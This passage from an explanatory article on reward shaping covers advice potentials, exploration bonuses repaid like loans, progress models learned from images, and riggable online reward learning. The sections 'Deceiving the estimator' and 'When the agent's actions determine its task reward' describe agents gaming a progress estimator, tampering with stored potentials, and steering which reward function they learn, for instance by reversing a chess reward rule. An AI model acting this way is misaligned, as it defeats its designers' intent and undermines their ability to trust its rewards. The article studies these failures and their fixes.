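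*Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice* (Behboudian, Satsangi and colleagues, 2020), which Harutyunyan co-wrote, showed that the claim that the conversion preserves the optimal policies was wrong. In the original proof, the total bonus was −Φ₀(s, a), where Φ₀ is the initial potential, so starting from 0 seemed to make the bonus harmless. That total is correct only for the agent's first action. For an action at time t, the remaining bonuses add up to −Φ_t(s, a), and by then the second learner has moved Φ_t away from 0. The rearranged equation already gave reason to doubt the claim, because a bonus that equals the advice on average also rewards the loops that the advice rewards.

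The earlier experiments had used only helpful advice. Behboudian and colleagues built a 2-by-2 grid in which the expert rewarded moves away from the goal. Agents with the converted advice did not learn the optimal policy, even with more exploration, but they learned it when the researchers added Φ_t(s, a) back before each choice. With helpful advice, however, the corrected agents learned more slowly than an agent with no advice. The potential kept becoming more negative during training, so the correction added back a more negative amount than those that had shaped the earlier rewards, which discouraged good moves.

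They therefore proposed leaving the reward alone. In their method, the agent learns its task values Q and the advice values Φ separately and chooses the action with the highest

Q(s, a) − ξΦ(s, a)

The weight ξ falls from 1 to 0 during training, so the agent eventually acts on the task reward alone. This preserved the optimal policy in the small grid and sped up learning when the advice was good. But the researchers tuned the speed of the decline separately for each case, which a designer can't do without knowing whether the advice is good. The best setting removed bad advice ten times as fast as good advice.

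### Exploration bonuses as loans

Intrinsic motivation means rewards that come from the agent's own learning rather than from the task, such as bonuses for reaching unfamiliar states. These rewards depend on what the agent has already seen, so no fixed potential can represent them. Forbes and colleagues make them safe by giving the agent its exploration bonuses as usual until the last step of the episode, then subtracting their whole discounted total. With γ = 0.99, a bonus of 1 received 100 steps before the end leads to a deduction of 2.73 on the last step, which equals 1 when discounted back to the time the agent received the bonus.

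This works if the bonuses do not depend on actions the agent has yet to take. At any moment, every future bonus will later be subtracted, so future bonuses cancel out, and the amount still to be subtracted for past bonuses is already fixed. The agent's next action therefore has no effect on the total. Most exploration bonuses meet this condition. An exception is empowerment, which rewards an agent for being in states where its future actions can have a large effect.

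*Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation*, a longer paper by Forbes, Villalobos-Arias and colleagues (2024), lets the designer choose when the agent gives each bonus back. If the agent receives a bonus of b and returns it k steps later, it gives back b/γᵏ, an amount that grows with the delay like a loan with interest. The agent must return every bonus in full exactly once, and never before receiving it. The paper proves that every potential-based bonus that preserves the optimal policies can take this form. With γ = 0.95 and a potential of 1 at Middle, for example, the delivery robot receives 0.95 on arriving and gives back 1 when it leaves a step later. If it waits at Middle instead, it loses 0.05 at every step, which corresponds to the interest.

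Taking back all the bonuses at the end can mislead an agent in training, because it loses a large amount of reward just as it reaches its goal. Forbes and colleagues therefore also tested a version that first subtracts the running average from each bonus, so that the final deduction averages about 0. In their experiments, an agent had to fetch a key, unlock a door and reach a goal within 640 steps. The bonus for visiting a location shrank with each visit.

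| Reward in training | Weak bonus: training steps | Weak bonus: episode length | Strong bonus: training steps | Strong bonus: episode length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No exploration bonus | 2.95 million | 35.9 | Never learned | 634.8 |
| Plain bonus | 1.46 million | 37.3 | 6.07 million | 62.0 |
| Bonus repaid at the end | 2.29 million | 37.1 | Never learned | 634.7 |
| Bonus repaid, average subtracted | 1.67 million | 36.4 | 1.26 million | 51.2 |

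The discount factor was 0.99 with the weak bonus and 0.995 with the strong one, so the two halves of the table differ in discount factor as well as bonus size. With the strong bonus, agents that kept their bonuses took about 11 more steps per episode than agents that repaid them, which suggests they took detours to collect more bonuses. Agents learned quickly when the average was subtracted and did not learn at all when it wasn't.

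For the weak bonus, the plain version led to the fastest learning, which shows a limit of the method. Forbes and colleagues suggest that in easy environments, an agent may discover that its bonuses are worthless before it has solved the task, and then stop exploring. They consider the late repayment an advantage because it delays this discovery. An agent that could predict the repayment perfectly would ignore the bonuses from the start. These bonuses, like any potential-based bonus, help only an agent that has not yet worked out the true values.

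### Potentials learned from images

A person can write down a potential for a grid but not easily for a robot that folds a shirt. Researchers therefore train models to estimate progress from images. When such a model supplies only the potential, its errors affect how quickly the agent learns but not which policy is best, whereas they can change the best policy when the model supplies the whole reward.

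Müller and Kudenko tested this difference in June 2026. They showed small vision-language models pairs of images from a robot's attempts and asked which image was closer to the goal. They used the answers to train a model that scores single images. They scaled its scores to lie between 0 and 0.9 and used them as the potential, which they set to 0 at the end of an episode. The upper limit is below the goal reward of 1, so a final step into the goal still earns a positive reward.

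The vision-language models were not very good at the comparisons, with accuracy ranging from 47.7 to 75.3 percent across seven tasks. Always choosing the same image would have been right 49.5 percent of the time. On four of the tasks, the model chose the second image in at least 80 percent of cases, regardless of what it showed. Shaping still improved on the task reward alone in every task, though only slightly in the two where the answers were no better than chance.

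The researchers also tried adding the scores of a similarly trained model directly to the task reward. This worked about as well as shaping in two of the five tasks in the main comparison but interfered with learning in the other three. Shaping differed mainly in rewarding the agent for changes in the score rather than for the score itself.

In another test, Müller and Kudenko replaced the vision-language model with a program whose accuracy they could set. When every answer was wrong, the potential led the agent away from the goal, and the agent did worse at first than one without shaping. It still learned to maximize the true task reward and eventually outperformed that agent. Müller and Kudenko think even misdirected shaping may have made the agent explore more efficiently. Clear gains in learning speed began at an accuracy of about 60 percent.

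*Event2Reward*, published in October 2026, tries to make the potential itself more accurate. Many progress models learn from successful demonstrations and treat elapsed time as a measure of progress. Elapsed time only increases, so such a model may report progress while a robot is dropping a cup. The researchers collected about 100,000 recordings of real robots, including failures, and marked where progress stalled, reversed or recovered. The model only had to learn that progress fell when the robot dropped the cup and rose again once the robot had recovered it, so nobody had to decide what percentage of the task remained after the drop.

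The model's estimates served as the potential, and completing the task earned a separate reward. Across 40 simulated tasks, the average success rate was 18.2 percentage points higher than with the completion reward alone. The table shows the results for real robots after 30 minutes of training.

| Tasks | Completion reward alone | Best earlier progress model | *Event2Reward* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three precise insertion tasks | 23.3% | 37.8% | 60.0% |
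| Three object manipulation tasks | 66.7% | 81.7% | 90.0% |

The researchers froze the progress model before the robots began to learn, so no revision between two moves could create a gain. Freezing a reward model had disastrous results in the Atari experiments of Ibarz and colleagues, but a frozen potential is safer because an agent cannot keep collecting reward by staying in or returning to a state the model overrates.

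This protection requires a model that scores states. Zhang and colleagues, in their survey of progress models for robots, describe other models that directly predict the change in progress between two images. These predictions need not cancel around a loop. If a model predicts a gain of 0.20 for a step forward and a loss of 0.15 for the same step back, the robot earns 0.05 per lap. Zhang and colleagues also warn that errors can accumulate when a system infers total progress from a chain of these predictions.

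### Deceiving the estimator

An agent may also find a way to raise the estimate without doing any work. Suppose a robot has completed 40 percent of a task, and the estimate used as the potential is 0.4. The robot turns a half-painted box so that only the painted side faces the camera, and the estimate rises to 0.9. Without discounting, the robot earns a reward of 0.5 for this.

If the robot turns the box back, it loses the 0.5 it gained, so it cannot collect more reward by repeating the trick. If it leaves the box turned until the episode ends and the final potential is 0, it loses 0.9 on the last step. Its bonuses for the episode then add up to the same total as those of a robot that did not use the trick. But if the designer keeps the final potential, as the October design Tev does, the robot that used the trick ends the episode with 0.9 instead of 0.4.

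Even then, the robot can gain no more than the range of the potential. If the estimate were used as the reward, the robot would earn 0.9 at every step while the box stayed turned, or 450 over 500 steps. With potential-based shaping and discounting, it would instead lose a small amount, (1 − γ)Φ, at each step while the potential stayed high.

The protection fails if the same model also decides whether the task is complete. In *Robo-Dopamine*, for example, a trick that raises estimated progress to 95 percent also earns the completion reward, which shaping does not correct. *Event2Reward* avoids this by taking the completion reward from the environment instead of its progress model. Dated potentials are also vulnerable because the training system must store the potential at each arrival. An agent that could lower the stored number would lose less reward on leaving, which would be tampering rather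 than gaming.

### When the agent's actions determine its task reward

An agent that learns its task reward while it acts poses a more serious problem, because it may be able to influence which reward function it ends up with. Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, in *Pitfalls of Learning a Reward Function Online*, illustrate this with a child who asks a parent which career to pursue. The parent's answer determines the child's reward, which is 10 for "banker" but only 1 for "doctor", because success as a doctor is harder to achieve.

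A learning process is uninfluenceable if facts about the world determine the reward function and the agent's actions can only reveal those facts. It is riggable if the agent can shift the expected reward function through its actions. Suppose a child asks one parent which career to pursue, and the answer determines the child's reward function. If the parents always agree, the process is uninfluenceable, since asking either one gives the same answer. If the child knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father will say "doctor", the process is riggable, because the child is choosing a reward function by choosing whom to ask instead of learning one.

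Now suppose that asking the mother costs 1, whichever career turns out to be right.

| Choice | Reward if judged as a banker | Reward if judged as a doctor |
|---|---|---|
| Ask the mother, who says "banker" | 9 | 0 |
| Ask the father, who says "doctor" | 10 | 1 |

Asking the mother scores 1 less than asking the father in both columns. But the child's choice of parent also determines which column applies. A child who asks the mother gets 9 from the first column, while one who asks the father gets 1 from the second. An agent that maximizes the reward it will eventually receive therefore asks the mother, even though this guarantees a lower score under every reward function it might learn.

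Armstrong and colleagues prove that the best policy never accepts a sure loss if the process is unriggable, meaning that no policy changes the expected reward function. Conversely, they prove that for every riggable process, some relabeling of the candidate reward functions makes the best policy accept a sure loss. Subtracting 1 from both reward functions when the agent asks the mother is one such relabeling.

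The result resembles a sure-loss argument such as Gustafsson's upfront money pump, in which an agent with cyclic preferences pays for something it could have kept for free. In both cases, the agent chooses an option when another was better by every standard considered. But the child's preferences are not cyclic. The child ranks the two choices by a single number, 9 against 1, so no trader could exploit it this way. The loss appears only when someone holds the reward function fixed and compares the rows of the table. As with reward farming, the agent is consistent and the loss falls on the designer, who wanted to find out which career was right.

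An agent can manipulate even an unriggable process. In another of their examples, a coin toss decides whether an agent plays white or black in a chess game, and the agent is supposed to try to win for that side. Before the toss, the agent can reverse the rule so that it is rewarded when the other side wins. The chance of being rewarded for a white win is one half either way, so the process is unriggable. The agent still reverses the rule because losing on purpose is much easier than winning.

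The researchers also trained agents in a small grid with money to the north, a stethoscope to the south and a parent on either side. Each step reduced the reward by 0.1. When the mother was certain to say "banker", the agent walked to her and back before taking the money and earned 9.5. Going straight to the money would have earned 9.9, but the agent could not count the full banker reward until it had her answer. When both parents would have said "doctor", the agent asked neither of them. Without an answer, it counted half of each reward function, so it took the money for a nominal 4.9. Under the correct reward function, this earned −0.1, while fetching the stethoscope would have earned 0.9.

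Potential-based shaping would not have helped, because it preserves the optimal policies of whatever task reward the learning process produces. Armstrong and colleagues instead made the reward function depend on what would have happened if the agent had followed a fixed default policy. In the grid, the default was to walk to the mother, so the correct reward was whatever she would have said. The agent then had no reason to prefer asking one person over another, or to avoid asking, because its actions could not change what she would have said.

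This solution requires the designer to settle much in advance, including the default policy and what counts as asking. It also conflicts with the usual way of repairing learned rewards. Armstrong and colleagues expect that a process will almost certainly be riggable if people can modify it while the agent is running. Such modifications include the annotators' corrections during training in the Atari experiments.
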